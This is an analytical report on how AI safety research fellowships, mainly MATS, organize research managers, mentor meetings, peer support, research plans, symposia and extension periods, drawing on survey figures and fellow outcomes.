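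Holmes describes a commitment to "servant leadership," which means treating the job as a service to the people one manages, and "radical candor," which means being frank with them while caring about them. These can conflict. Holmes found challenging fellows less natural than supporting them and had to make a conscious effort to question their plans, conclusions, and reasons for thinking the work would reduce risk. Holmes argues that being too deferential fails the fellow. If a manager offers much encouragement and little criticism early in a project, the fellow may start a series of uninformative experiments.

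A research manager can be tempted to help the fellow carry out the plan more efficiently without asking whether it is a good plan. The fellow usually knows more about the topic, the mentor has already approved the direction, and the manager may want to remain someone the fellow likes talking to. But a main program lasts about 12 weeks, so three weeks spent on an experiment that could never have worked takes up a quarter of it.

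*What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* warns that well-meaning managers can stifle researchers with too much structure. It describes a technical manager in London whose team was unhappy about having to write each morning what they would achieve that day, write again in the evening, and prepare slides for their weekly one-to-one meetings. The post favors frank feedback, but advises managers to raise only the few most important points at once and to pick a good time to do so.

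Holmes's list of services also includes daily updates, but Holmes offered them to fellows who wanted them, while the manager in the example required them of everyone. A fellow who drifts without deadlines may welcome daily updates, but one who needs a few uninterrupted days to think will find them frustrating.

Both pieces of advice can be right, because a manager can be strict about whether an experiment could change anyone's mind and relaxed about when the fellow works on it. The manager doesn't need to know better than the fellow to challenge an experiment. Anyone can ask "What would you do differently if this came out the other way?", and a fellow who has no answer should probably take the question to their mentor. Holmes and the other post draw on personal experience, and neither compares fellows whose managers challenged them with fellows whose managers didn't.

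### Senior research managers

Research managers need someone to turn to as well. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a 2026 post by someone who managed six research groups at the MARS fellowship, lists the emotional toll of managing others among the job's main drawbacks. Managers also face problems they can't solve alone, such as a mentor who has stopped replying.

MATS has therefore added another layer. A senior research manager typically leads three or four research managers, according to the 2025 notice, or one to four, according to the current one. The senior manager meets each of them weekly to discuss their fellows' progress, advise them and help them improve. Some senior managers also support fellows of their own. According to the 2025 notice, each team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows, depending on what the fellows and their mentors need. With four managers, that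 would be five to 16 fellows each, and a manager with 16 could hardly give each one the attention Holmes describes.

After becoming a senior manager, Holmes directly managed half as many fellows as before. Holmes spent less than half of the week working with fellows and their mentors, and the rest on other managers and internal projects, which Holmes often found less rewarding. Holmes took over difficult questions from other managers and ran a weekly session where the London team discussed anonymized hard cases. A manager who had never dealt with a fellow about to quit could learn there from a colleague who had.

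A senior manager can also notice problems that streams share. If fellows under three different managers are all waiting for the same dataset, none of those managers may realize it, but a senior manager who meets all three every week has a good chance of noticing.

MATS holds senior managers responsible for their team's results, which it measures by feedback from fellows and mentors and by whether fellows complete their milestones. These measures are reasonable, but they could discourage managers from challenging fellows as Holmes recommends. A manager who talks a fellow out of a bad project may get a worse rating that month than one who helps the fellow finish it. Senior managers could guard against this by asking in their weekly meetings which plans each manager has questioned lately and what happened next.

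## What do weekly mentor meetings and peer groups each contribute?

Research managers can question a plan, but fellows get most of their expert advice from their mentors, usually at a weekly meeting. Mentors also answer messages between meetings and comment on drafts. Fellows rely on one another for much of the rest of the week.

### What mentors do each week

Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 reported an average of three hours a week with their mentors. If all of that time had been one-on-one, the 63 fellows would have needed 189 mentor hours a week, or more than nine hours from each of 20 mentors. The actual load was probably smaller, because everyone at a group meeting can count the same hour. A fellow with three hours of contact still works without the mentor for more than 90% of a 40-hour week.

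MATS calls its mentorship "intentionally varied", and its surveys show this variation. About half of the fellows in the summer of 2023 said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of their project, while the rest had mentors who discussed the details of carrying it out. Mentors also split roughly into two groups by how much time they gave, but MATS found no correlation between a mentor's hours and their interest in details. Some fellows therefore talked with their mentor at length about strategy but got no help with code, while others got help with code but little discussion of strategy.

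Mentors also differ in how much they control the choice of project. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows said they had total creative control, another quarter picked from a list or received an assignment, and the rest were somewhere in between. The following winter, mentors most often shaped a fellow's project without assigning it. Both extremes still appear in the autumn 2026 listing from MATS. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction and let fellows choose the tactics, while one biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything in the field, if the mentor agrees.

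The weekly routine differed across three recent streams. In the summer of 2026, a stream on AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do) offered an hour a week to go through the fellow's research log, a record of experiments and results. The mentor also encouraged daily Slack updates and typically answered questions within two days. A more mathematical stream that summer, also listed by MATS, offered each fellow an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators might join. In an autumn stream on pandemic modeling, the mentor offered 30 to 60 minutes a week and expected a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the same lab to also help the fellow about once a week.

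Written updates let a mentor catch a mistake before the next meeting. One fellow in winter 2023–24, who rated mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, had a mentor who read their updates every day, answered questions, and sent new ideas several times a week. Fellows who wait for the meeting can lose more time. In early 2026, a fellow whose stream met on Thursdays sometimes learned at the meeting that a full day's work could never have succeeded.

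Updates help only if the mentor reads them, and a mentor who takes two days to reply can't do much for a fellow who needs help the same day. The mentors of one autumn 2026 stream prefer to write longer comments in the fellow's draft.

### Individual and group meetings

A mentor can save time by meeting several fellows at once. Arthur Conmy's summer 2026 stream had a one-hour group meeting each week. Conmy often arranged individual meetings at short notice too, to ask how fellows were doing and deal with matters not directly related to the project.

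Group meetings work best when everyone in them is working on the same thing. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda describes having fellows write a paper in pairs, with each pair getting 90 minutes of his time a week and some support on Slack. With eight fellows, that is four meetings and six hours a week. If he spent those six hours on individual meetings, each fellow would get only 45 minutes on their paper.

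When four fellows with separate projects share a one-hour meeting, each gets about 15 minutes on their own work and spends the other 45 listening. They may learn a lot from hearing the mentor criticize someone else's experiment, but they will leave with most of their own questions unanswered.

All of Nanda's recent fellows have published their work as co-first authors at a leading machine learning conference. But he chooses them after a trial that includes a paired research sprint, so they might have done equally well working alone.

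Fellows may also be less frank in a group, since someone who is three weeks behind may not want to say so in front of people who are on schedule. One mentor gave up group meetings after hearing from a research manager, though Rocket and colleagues don't record what fellows disliked about them. The mentor estimated that research management had improved meetings with fellows by 25% to 50%. This is one person's impression, but a mentor who saw no problem with the group meetings would have had no reason to change them.

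Individual meetings take more of the mentor's time. Meeting four fellows separately for half an hour each takes twice as long as meeting them together for an hour. New York University's alignment research group chose a compromise that winter, with an hour a week for each project, occasional individual meetings, and meetings of the whole stream. This seems a good arrangement for a busy mentor, because fellows can discuss shared problems together and still have a chance to raise private ones.

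Some mentors offer both individual meetings and group time every week. Alex Turner, who mentors a stream called Team Shard with Alex Cloud, meets each fellow for about 45 minutes and also has lunch with the team in person. In advertising the stream, Turner contrasts this with a weekly half-hour call with a remote mentor. At lunch, a fellow can ask a small question without deciding whether it's worth a message, though lunch doesn't replace a careful look at the fellow's results.

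### How fellows help one another

Fellows can get the quickest help from people on the same project. In MATS's Anthropic stream, some teams hold short daily standups without their mentors, where each person says what they are working on. A teammate already knows the code and the aim of the experiment, so a fellow can ask about a bug without first explaining the project. Teammates are also likely to notice when someone has spent three days on a side issue.

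People in other streams are useful because they know different things. One fellow in early 2026 avoided two dead ends after learning over dinner that other researchers were already pursuing the same ideas. A mentor might have known this too, but the fellow would have had to bring up both ideas at a meeting. Some fellows in the summer of 2023 also worked on projects with people from other streams.

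Weekly lightning talks help fellows learn whom to ask for help. In the summer of 2023, these were informal five-minute presentations of fellows' research. Speakers practice in front of a friendly audience, and listeners find out who has used a method they are about to try. A couple of fellows also gave full seminars that summer, which their peers rated well even compared with those given by experienced researchers.

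Living and working together makes such conversations easier, and remote fellows miss most of this. During the winter 2023–24 program, the median fellow gained five potential collaborators, but remote fellows reported smaller increases in their connections. Some fellows also felt more isolated once the main program ended.

Some fellows don't seek help from others even when they work in the same building. Mentors have noticed that many fellows waste a lot of time trying to solve problems alone, while the most promising find another fellow or a local researcher who can help, which also saves the mentor time. A research manager can help by asking a stuck fellow who else in the building has used the same tool.

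Peers are limited as advisers because most of them are new to the field too. Two beginners can usually tell whether their code runs, but they may have much more trouble telling whether its results mean anything. If they agree with each other, they may also be less inclined to check with the mentor.

### How much do fellows value their peers?

Of the 61 MATS fellows who answered in the winter of 2023–24, 38% (about 23) called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Half of the others (about 19) chose their peers.

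Former MATS fellows rated their peers higher than mentorship. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

In the survey, about seven more former fellows said their peers were at least significantly valuable than said the same of their mentors. This doesn't show that peers mattered more, because a former fellow who thought the mentor was the best thing about MATS and the peers were a significant help would have counted equally toward both percentages. More than half of the former fellows didn't answer, and those who did may have been the ones who had kept in touch with people from the program.

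Still, former fellows had good reason to rate their peers highly, because a peer can become a colleague for years, while a mentor's help may end with the project. In the same survey, 63% said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, compared with 54% who had met a mentor or adviser. One former fellow wrote that being an independent researcher was "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and that these connections had helped enormously.

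Peers may help newcomers the most. In the summer of 2023, 61% of fellows said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. Fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organization tended to attribute more of the value to their mentors, even after MATS adjusted for their mentor ratings. MATS suggests that these fellows already had connections in the field and so gained less from meeting people. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation in a cohort of 60.

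Mentors also deserve some credit for the help fellows get from their peers, because they choose most of the people a fellow meets in the office. If a program admitted people less carefully, conversations over lunch would probably be less helpful.

### The strategy discussion groups

Fellows were much less enthusiastic about scheduled discussions with one another. In the summer of 2023, MATS asked them to take a general course on alignment, with four discussion sessions led by a teaching assistant. About a quarter went to none of the sessions, and only about 15% went to all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told their fellows to give the course low priority.

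That winter, strategy discussions replaced the course for seven weeks. Former fellows and others from the field led them, on questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce risk. The median fellow attended four of the seven. Just over half (51%) would have preferred fewer discussions, and another 5.7% many fewer.

The fellows gave several reasons:

- The discussions lasted an hour to an hour and a half, but one fellow said that with the reading they took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached.
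- Another found them basic for anyone who already read LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post.
- Two said that some of the content would have come up in ordinary conversation anyway.
- Many wanted the discussion leaders to guide the conversation more firmly.
- One wanted more technical readings, of the kind people may not work through without a push.

A fellow who went to all seven, at half a day each, would have spent three and a half working days on them in a ten-week program. That might be worthwhile for someone who had never thought about AI strategy, but not for someone who had been reading about it for years. Both kinds of fellows were in the same groups and had the same reading list.

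The discussions had one advantage over casual conversation, which was that MATS assigned people to groups at random, so one fellow met more of the cohort than they would have otherwise. The same fellow found the groups a good chance to speak to a few people who didn't talk much about subjects other than AI safety. Another fellow thought holding more of the sessions at the start would have helped people get to know each other.

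Besides making the groups optional, MATS decided to hold more sessions early, give the leaders better guidance, and update the readings. These changes fit the complaints, which were mostly about the groups' timing, level and leadership. One drawback of optional groups is that fellows who know least about the field may not realize what they are missing. A mentor or research manager who notices a gap in a fellow's knowledge can encourage them to join.

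### Can peers and managers make up for an absent mentor?

Several fellows in the winter of 2023–24 got little help from their mentors. One of them relied on guidance from a research manager and other fellows, and valued the intellectual freedom, but still rated the mentorship as adding little or no value.

A remote fellow had a harder time, meeting their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last two or three weeks, mostly to report what they had done. They got almost no help with the project on Slack and did it mostly alone "with the help of others." The mentor did offer emotional support and introduced the fellow to some useful people. Even a mentor with very little time can make introductions that a newcomer would struggle to get elsewhere.

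A third fellow had two mentors and still felt mostly on their own. One mentor wanted the fellow to write code without discussing the larger questions, which the fellow didn't realize soon enough. The other was easier to get along with but left the research direction quite open. A research manager could have helped by asking both mentors in the first week what they expected, but the fellow would still have needed someone to help choose a direction.

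Peers and managers are least able to supply that kind of judgment. One fellow who rated mentorship most valuable said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on which directions to pursue. When fellows say they managed well enough without much mentoring, we can believe they finished their projects, but they can't easily tell whether better projects were available.

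Mentors with little time can still be useful. Another fellow wished their mentor had had more time, but found the time she did have extremely valuable. Across the first four programs, though, MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very limited time for their fellows or less mentoring experience, while the most valuable had more of both. MATS doesn't separate the two effects, so we can't tell whether a fellow would do better with one hour from an experienced mentor or four from a new one.

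This finding suggests that peers alone don't make up for a weak mentor, since the former fellows in the survey had plenty of peers. It provides almost no evidence about research managers, because MATS introduced them only after the last of those four programs.

Fellows can cope with an absent mentor more easily if they expect it. Former fellows quoted in the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* advised their successors to plan for "potential mentor absence" and to discuss beforehand how much support the mentor would give. This could also help fellows at the start of the main program. If the match is bad enough, a fellow may be able to change mentors, as a few did in the summer of 2023.

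The best substitute for a mentor is probably another experienced researcher. One former fellow said that the most valuable part of MATS was absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world, and that people other than the mentor could provide this. A fellow in the winter of 2023–24 learned a lot about machine learning engineering from a mentor's collaborator. Some streams now plan for this kind of help. The Anthropic stream gives some projects co-mentors, and fellows at the Alignment Research Center typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

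These people are busy too, and a co-mentor from the same company may be no easier to reach than the mentor. The pandemic modeling stream has an easier option: its postdocs and PhD students, who have less experience than the mentor but know the methods and can look at a fellow's model every week.

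## How do programs settle what a fellow will work on?

If a fellow learns in week five of a ten-week program that their experiment can't answer their question, they have lost half the program. This can easily happen when a mentor sees the work only once a week, because the two will have met only four or five times by then. Newcomers also have trouble noticing the problem themselves. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate their own research taste. On the scale Rocket and colleagues describe, a 3 out of 10 meant seldom being confident about when to abandon a direction, and a 5 meant knowing you were stuck but not necessarily what would work better. Fellows' ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points during the program, but most had to choose a project before they could benefit from the improvement.

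In summer 2023, more fellows called their publication record a career obstacle at the end of the program than at the start. The following winter, the number fell during the program, although more than 60% still named it at the end. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows concentrated on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish. That matches what MATS staff saw, but the two cohorts also had different fellows and mostly different mentors.

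MATS lists willingness to revise or abandon an initial idea among the traits of fellows who do well, but changing direction is much less disruptive in week two than in week seven.

Most MATS fellows work out a project with their mentor in the early weeks, while they are learning how the mentor likes to work and what counts as good progress. In MATS's autumn 2026 listing, the mentors of two biosecurity streams offered a short list of projects and a meeting to discuss which suited the fellow. The mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them) set the direction but said they didn't yet know exactly what the project would be. At the Alignment Research Center, most fellows work on several projects, so a poor first choice does less damage.

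Some programs and mentors have a more formal process, which can begin before the fellow has a place.

### A trial before admission

Neel Nanda makes applicants do research with a partner before he decides whom to supervise. In November 2023 he took 30 trainees into a five-week online training phase. For three weeks they watched him do research live, brainstormed open problems, attended lectures on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), and read papers together. They also worked on research challenges, often programming in pairs, and debated whether the field was useful.

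The trainees then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose ten of them for the main program, mostly based on their sprints. The pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects in Berkeley, so they arrived in January with some early results and a mentor who already knew the project.

Two weeks of working together can show how a pair responds to a failed experiment, which an application form can't. But a strong researcher may do badly because of a weak partner, and trainees competing for a place may choose a problem that gives a neat result quickly over one that matters more.

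The trial also takes up the time of people who don't get in. That winter, 24 trainees received a stipend of $4,800, and 15 other participants received none because funds were short. Rocket and colleagues think the training was probably worthwhile even for those who went no further. They point out that many people chose to audit it, knowing they couldn't progress. As far as MATS knows, none of the 14 auditors completed the sprint, though they were allowed to. Their interest is good evidence that people valued the teaching, but not that the sprint was worth two weeks to someone who wouldn't get a place.

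Nanda has since made the trial larger and more selective. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, from February 2 to March 6. About eight would continue to a 12-week research phase from June 1 to August 21. In the previous round, trainees prepared part-time for three weeks, partly by doing projects that lasted a few days, and then did a full-time sprint in pairs.

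If the sprint again lasts two weeks, the 24 people who don't advance spend a combined 48 weeks on it, while the eight who do advance spend a combined 96 weeks in the research phase. The trial therefore uses a lot of labor for the number of fellows it produces, though some who don't advance also benefit. Nanda says that in one earlier cohort he helped eight to ten such trainees write papers based on their sprints, and that five found other mentors at MATS. He also warns that some people find the competition very stressful.

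The 2026 schedule leaves about 12 weeks between the trial and the research phase, compared with just over two weeks in the winter of 2023–24. A pair could use that time to read and plan, but another group might publish the same result before June. A longer gap makes the trial more a way to choose people than projects.

### Protected time at the start

Fellows at GovAI, a London-based organization that studies how to govern advanced AI, settle on their own projects after admission. The three-month fellowship covers both research and applied work. GovAI's job notice *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes this process.

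Before the fellows arrive, GovAI staff collect project suggestions from colleagues and outside contacts, recruit supervisors, and pair each fellow with one. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring which project would be most valuable, with advice from their supervisor, their research manager and others at GovAI, and the remaining ten weeks carrying it out. The research manager comments on the plan and makes sure the fellow has clear goals and a timeline. Fellows also criticize one another's unfinished work at regular meetings.

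A GovAI fellow already has a place in the program, so they can admit in week two that an idea doesn't work. They can also consult people with no stake in the idea, which helps if their supervisor suggested it and is slow to see that it's bad.

Exploring a topic through conversations suits policy research. A fellow who wants to study how governments could inspect data centers could learn in two weeks of conversations whether the necessary records exist, who has already written about them, and which officials would use the answer. Machine learning projects more often fail for reasons that can't be discovered by talking, such as a model that never shows the behavior the fellow wants to study. To find such problems, the fellow needs to spend the two weeks running small experiments.

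Anthropic's mentors at MATS begin with a session where they pitch projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out and look for reasons they might fail before submitting their preferences. In the second week they receive a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor. This process is quicker than GovAI's, partly because a mentor has already judged most of the ideas worth doing. A fellow who likes one mentor's project but another's way of mentoring may have to choose, though a second mentor can sometimes join.

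Exploration has to save more time than it takes. If a wrong choice wastes five weeks, a program that sets aside two weeks only for exploration has to prevent two in five fellows from making one just to recover that time. The required share is probably lower, because fellows would spend part of those two weeks reading and meeting people anyway. GovAI doesn't report how many fellows change their minds during the two weeks, which would be the most useful number for a program considering the same approach.

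### The research plan

MATS also makes every fellow write down and defend their choice in the research plan. This has usually been due halfway through, although MATS's *Program Overview* put the deadline at about one month in. According to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the assignment for that summer's cohort, the plan should be about two to five pages long and take five to eight hours. It had to contain:

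- a one-line description and a short abstract;
- a threat model, which explains how advanced AI might cause the harm in question, or a factor that makes such harm more likely;
- a theory of change, which explains how the project might reduce that risk, how it might fail, and why the fellow chose it over others;
- the research and outputs planned for the program;
- possible work afterward.

Graders could award 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for the planned work. For the threat model, they checked whether the fellow had explained how important, solvable and neglected the problem was. For the theory of change, they looked for key assumptions, possible misuse of the research, and clear reasoning. For the planned work, they wanted specific outputs, enough time and compute, and an explanation of how the timeline would change if the research didn't work. This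 explanation is especially useful for scoping, because a fellow who can't give one probably has no backup project.

In the summer of 2023, one staff member and seven former fellows graded the plans and gave an average of 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change. Ten former fellows graded the plans that winter, and the median was 76. Rocket and colleagues conclude that most fellows can formulate and present a research plan effectively. The scores show that fellows could meet most of the rubric's requirements, but it is much easier for a grader to see that a plan has a timeline than to tell whether the timeline is realistic, particularly in a specialty the grader doesn't know.

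The plan comes too late to have much influence on which project a fellow chooses. A fellow who starts thinking about failure modes in week five has already been working on the project for weeks. In 2024, MATS told fellows to expect feedback on their plans by the end of the program, when it would be too late to use it there. Any help with scoping had to come from writing the plan or from sharing drafts with the mentor, the research manager and other fellows, which MATS encouraged. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS also held workshops on making research ideas concrete and on theories of change.

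The grades and comments were more useful for later grant applications. MATS modeled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks to humanity's future, and many fellows reused parts of it when they applied there. That winter, 42 fellows applied for money to continue their research, and 30 succeeded. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

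Rocket and colleagues credit a redesigned plan and the workshops with making grant writing much less of an obstacle. Fellows had gained almost as much confidence the previous summer, though, when 70% started unconfident and 80% finished confident. The redesign doesn't seem to have made much difference to confidence, though it may have helped in other ways.

MATS has also used plan grades as one factor in admission to the extension, but it told the 2024 fellows that their mentor's assessment would count for more. Some fellows in the summer of 2023 neglected the plan because they didn't intend to apply or already had funding. Some mentors told their fellows to give it low priority and focus on the research. The 2024 assignment included a similar caution that the plan "should not get in the way of conducting research."

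Those mentors had a point if the project was already going well. Eight hours is only 2% of a 400-hour program, but a fellow who knows what to do next may gain little from explaining it to a stranger. A fellow without a clear direction probably needs the exercise most, and may also be most eager to skip it. A mentor could reasonably excuse the first fellow from all but the essentials, but should be more hesitant to excuse the second.

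A short draft in the second week would be more useful for scoping. It could leave out the long account of AI risk and state only what the fellow hopes to learn, what the first experiment is, and what result would make them stop. The full version could stay where it is, for grants and the extension.

### The symposium

The other milestone is a presentation at the end of the program. Before the winter of 2023–24, MATS fitted fellows' talks into one day by using two rooms at once, so people had to miss half of them. That winter, it spread the talks over two days, and fellows spoke for ten minutes each to one another and to Bay Area researchers. By 2026, MATS had replaced the talks with posters.

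Audience members graded each talk, with 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered, and 20 for style. The average score was 86 out of 100, the same as the previous summer. Each talk received at least four evaluations, and 15 on average, so one harsh or generous grader probably affected these scores less than the plan scores. But many graders were the speaker's friends and colleagues, who may have graded generously.

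The symposium date can influence which project a fellow picks. A fellow who has to present a result in week ten has a reason to choose a question they can answer by then. This discourages vague projects, but also ambitious ones that might produce no results for six months. Fellows who expect to join the extension can worry less about this, since they can present the first part of a longer project.

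### Do plan scores predict anything?

If graders can recognize a good plan, fellows whose plans score well should go on to do better research. *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) tests this for MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, the last of which ran from January to March 2026. SRP (Scholar Research Plan) and FRP (Final Research Plan) are two names for the same assignment. The page appears to use MATS's own data, but it has no named author, so its figures deserve less trust than those in MATS's retrospectives.

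The test uses rank correlation, which compares how fellows rank by plan score with how they rank by another measure. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Cohort | With mentor's evaluation | With having published | With number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
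| Eighth | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Ninth | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These correlations are weak. If you picked two fellows from the seventh cohort at random and guessed that the one with the better plan also had the better mentor evaluation, you would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be about 54% for the eighth cohort and about 52% for the ninth. These estimates assume that both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve.

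Chance could account for much of this pattern. With 72 fellows, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation between about zero and 0.44. With 86 fellows, a measured 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.15 and 0.27. These ranges overlap so much that the apparent decline from one cohort to the next may not be real. Across all three cohorts combined, the correlation is about 0.13, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

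The plan scores are probably noisy too. Teammates may submit a single plan, so its score can't show which of them is the better researcher. A fellow whose mentor told them to ignore the assignment may score poorly and still do excellent work.

Another explanation is that graders and mentors value different things. In the 2024 rubric, 60 of the 100 points were for the threat model and theory of change, so a fellow could score well by explaining convincingly why the work mattered and still be slow at running experiments. The ninth cohort had a new, more ambitious rubric and the weakest correlation, possibly because the new rubric was further from what mentors care about. But the fellows changed too, and the drop is small enough to be chance.

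Mentors' evaluations also don't distinguish well between a fellow's different strengths. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its mission. According to *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, another page of the same unsigned analysis, a single overall factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. A mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments tends to rate everything else highly too. If a fellow's plan showed an unusually good understanding of AI risk, the mentor's rating for knowledge might not reflect it.

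These evaluations are also hard to predict by any means, partly because MATS has already turned away most of the weaker applicants. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, the index to the same pages, reports that information from applications accounts for between 8 and 34% of the variation in mentors' evaluations. A correlation of 0.23 corresponds to about 5%. The comparison favors applications because they combine many pieces of information, but graders read the plans weeks into the fellows' research and might have been expected to predict the evaluations better than this.

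The publication results are weaker evidence. The page is dated May 10, 2026, about six weeks after the ninth cohort finished, so few of those fellows would have had time to publish a paper. Earlier cohorts had more time, but their correlations were also near zero. Publication also depends on the topic, the mentor and what a fellow does next, and some useful policy work never becomes a paper.

These figures don't measure whether writing a plan helps. The scores could fail to predict who did best even if the exercise improved every fellow's project by the same amount. A fellow might even write a bad plan, realize why it was bad, and switch to a better project. The unsigned analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes fellows think the project through, but not substituting the score for the mentor's opinion. That seems right, since the assignment takes little work.

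*Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses*, a summary from the same source, points out that MATS still has to decide what it wants the grades to measure. For admission to the extension, a score that only repeated the mentor's opinion would add nothing, but one that captured how much a project might reduce risk would be useful even if it didn't match mentors' ratings. MATS could start by having two graders score the same plans independently. If they disagreed about which plans were best, the scores would be mostly noise, and it would be unfair to use those scores to decide who stays.

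## What does an extension period add?

Most MATS fellows now stay on for the extension, because 10 or 12 weeks is often too short to finish a paper. In early 2026, the mentors of Team Shard had their fellows explore ideas for about five of the 12 weeks, according to *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*. Most other streams seem to have spent two weeks or less on this, but even they had only about ten weeks left to run experiments, find their flaws, run them again and write up the results.

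Almost all the fellows who continued in spring 2024 told Bartsch they did so because they felt they had only just built up momentum by the end of the main program and were far from having publishable results. The extension gave them time, with fewer events, less contact with their mentors and more control over their own work. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS, partly because it was easier to work with people from other streams.

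### How the extension has grown

MATS held its winter 2022–23 extension in London with help from Conjecture, an AI safety company there. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) lists a $245,000 grant for the extension. The extension a year later lasted four months, and MATS told applicants that admission would depend largely on their mentor's endorsement and outside funding.

The executive team also considered research plan grades. According to Rocket and colleagues, the team valued outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, partly because it meant someone outside MATS had evaluated the research. Of the 63 fellows that winter, 50 applied to continue and MATS accepted 36.

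In 2025, MATS still expected fellows to raise money midway through the main program to cover their living costs, housing and office space during the extension. A fellow with five weeks of results therefore had to take time away from research to write grant proposals. A funder's slow decision could also delay a good project.

MATS now arranges the funding itself. In its call for winter 2027 applicants, MATS offers a stipend of $7,680 a month during the extension and covers housing and compute. The stipend totals $46,080 over six months, compared with $19,200 for the 12-week main program. The table compares the 2024 extension with the current one.

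| | April to July 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Fellows | 36 | 70 to 80 in recent cohorts |
| Applicants accepted | 72% | About 80% |
| Share of the whole cohort continuing | 57% | About 75% |
| Basis for admission | Mentor's endorsement, research plan, outside funding | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of work from the main program |
| Funding | Mostly grants that fellows won themselves | Arranged by MATS |

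Fellows no longer have to interrupt their research to raise money, but MATS has lost an independent opinion on their projects. Grantmakers used to decide whether to fund fellows from their own budgets, whereas MATS now recruits the reviewers. Blind review protects fellows from favoritism, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent of the program.

MATS gives inconsistent figures for admission to its extension. In its call for winter 2027 applicants, it says that more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, but in its autumn 2026 announcement, it says that more than 80% of all fellows do. MATS also told applicants in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue. If MATS accepts 80% of the fellows who apply and they all take their places, about 94% of fellows must apply for 75% to continue. MATS probably left out the words "who apply" in the autumn announcement.

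By any of these figures, continuing has become normal. In a July 2026 job notice, MATS says extension fellows come from the strongest in the main program, while *What I like about MATS and Research Management* says the extension is open to those who "meet a minimum standard." The second description seems more accurate, since three in four continue.

MATS estimates that fellows collectively spend about 60% of their time with the program in the extension. This is about right if three quarters of them stay for six months after a 12-week main program. If the same three quarters stayed for a year, it would be 76%. So most of the research MATS funds now happens after the most supervised phase.

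Other programs offer extensions too. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, reported that 70% of the fellows in a recent cohort who applied to continue received funding for up to six months.

### What happened to the spring 2024 fellows

Bartsch studied the extension that ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. The study draws on a survey of 16 fellows (mostly in London) at the end of the extension, surveys or interviews with 18 fellows about five months later, and discussions with MATS staff. The later results leave out half of the 36 fellows, and there was no comparison group.

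All the fellows worked full-time and nobody left early. A third fell short of their output goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them.

About 75% published their research in some form, whether a paper, a blog post or code. The study is inconsistent about how many got a paper through peer review. According to its summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. According to the body, 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. With 36 fellows, that means either about 15 people or about 20.

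We can't recover the right number from the percentages, because no whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 rounds to 57%. The study also doesn't separate main conference papers from workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted. The safest reading is that roughly half of the fellows had a peer-reviewed paper of some kind.

The career results are clearer when converted to numbers of people. Of the 18 people in the follow-up, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, three were unemployed, and one was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. Another had co-founded Decode Research, a safety organization. If the study counted nobody twice, three people fall outside these groups.

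The summary lists only one person (6%) at technical safety organizations, while the body lists three (about 17%) who found work at established organizations. Counting three brings the total to 18. Both figures can be correct if two of the three went to organizations that don't specialize in safety, and one fellow did take a technical job unrelated to safety at a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models).

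The body also describes most fellows as working on AI safety three months after the program, while the summary gives the interval as five months. The data are from early December 2024, a little over four months after the extension ended.

Three unemployed people are too few to give a reliable unemployment rate. If everyone who didn't respond had found work, the rate for all 36 fellows would be 8%. If half of them hadn't, it would be 33%. Some of the independent researchers were also still looking for permanent jobs, so they may not have been much more secure than the unemployed fellows.

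Nobody who had planned to join a frontier lab had clearly succeeded, and at least one person who had tried was unemployed. According to the summary, most fellows wanted such a job, but this is hard to reconcile with the survey at the end of the extension. About 43% of the 16 respondents (seven people) named an existing organization as their first choice, and that category included places other than frontier labs. The finding therefore covers only a handful of people a few months into their search, and some may have succeeded later.

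### Research management when mentors step back

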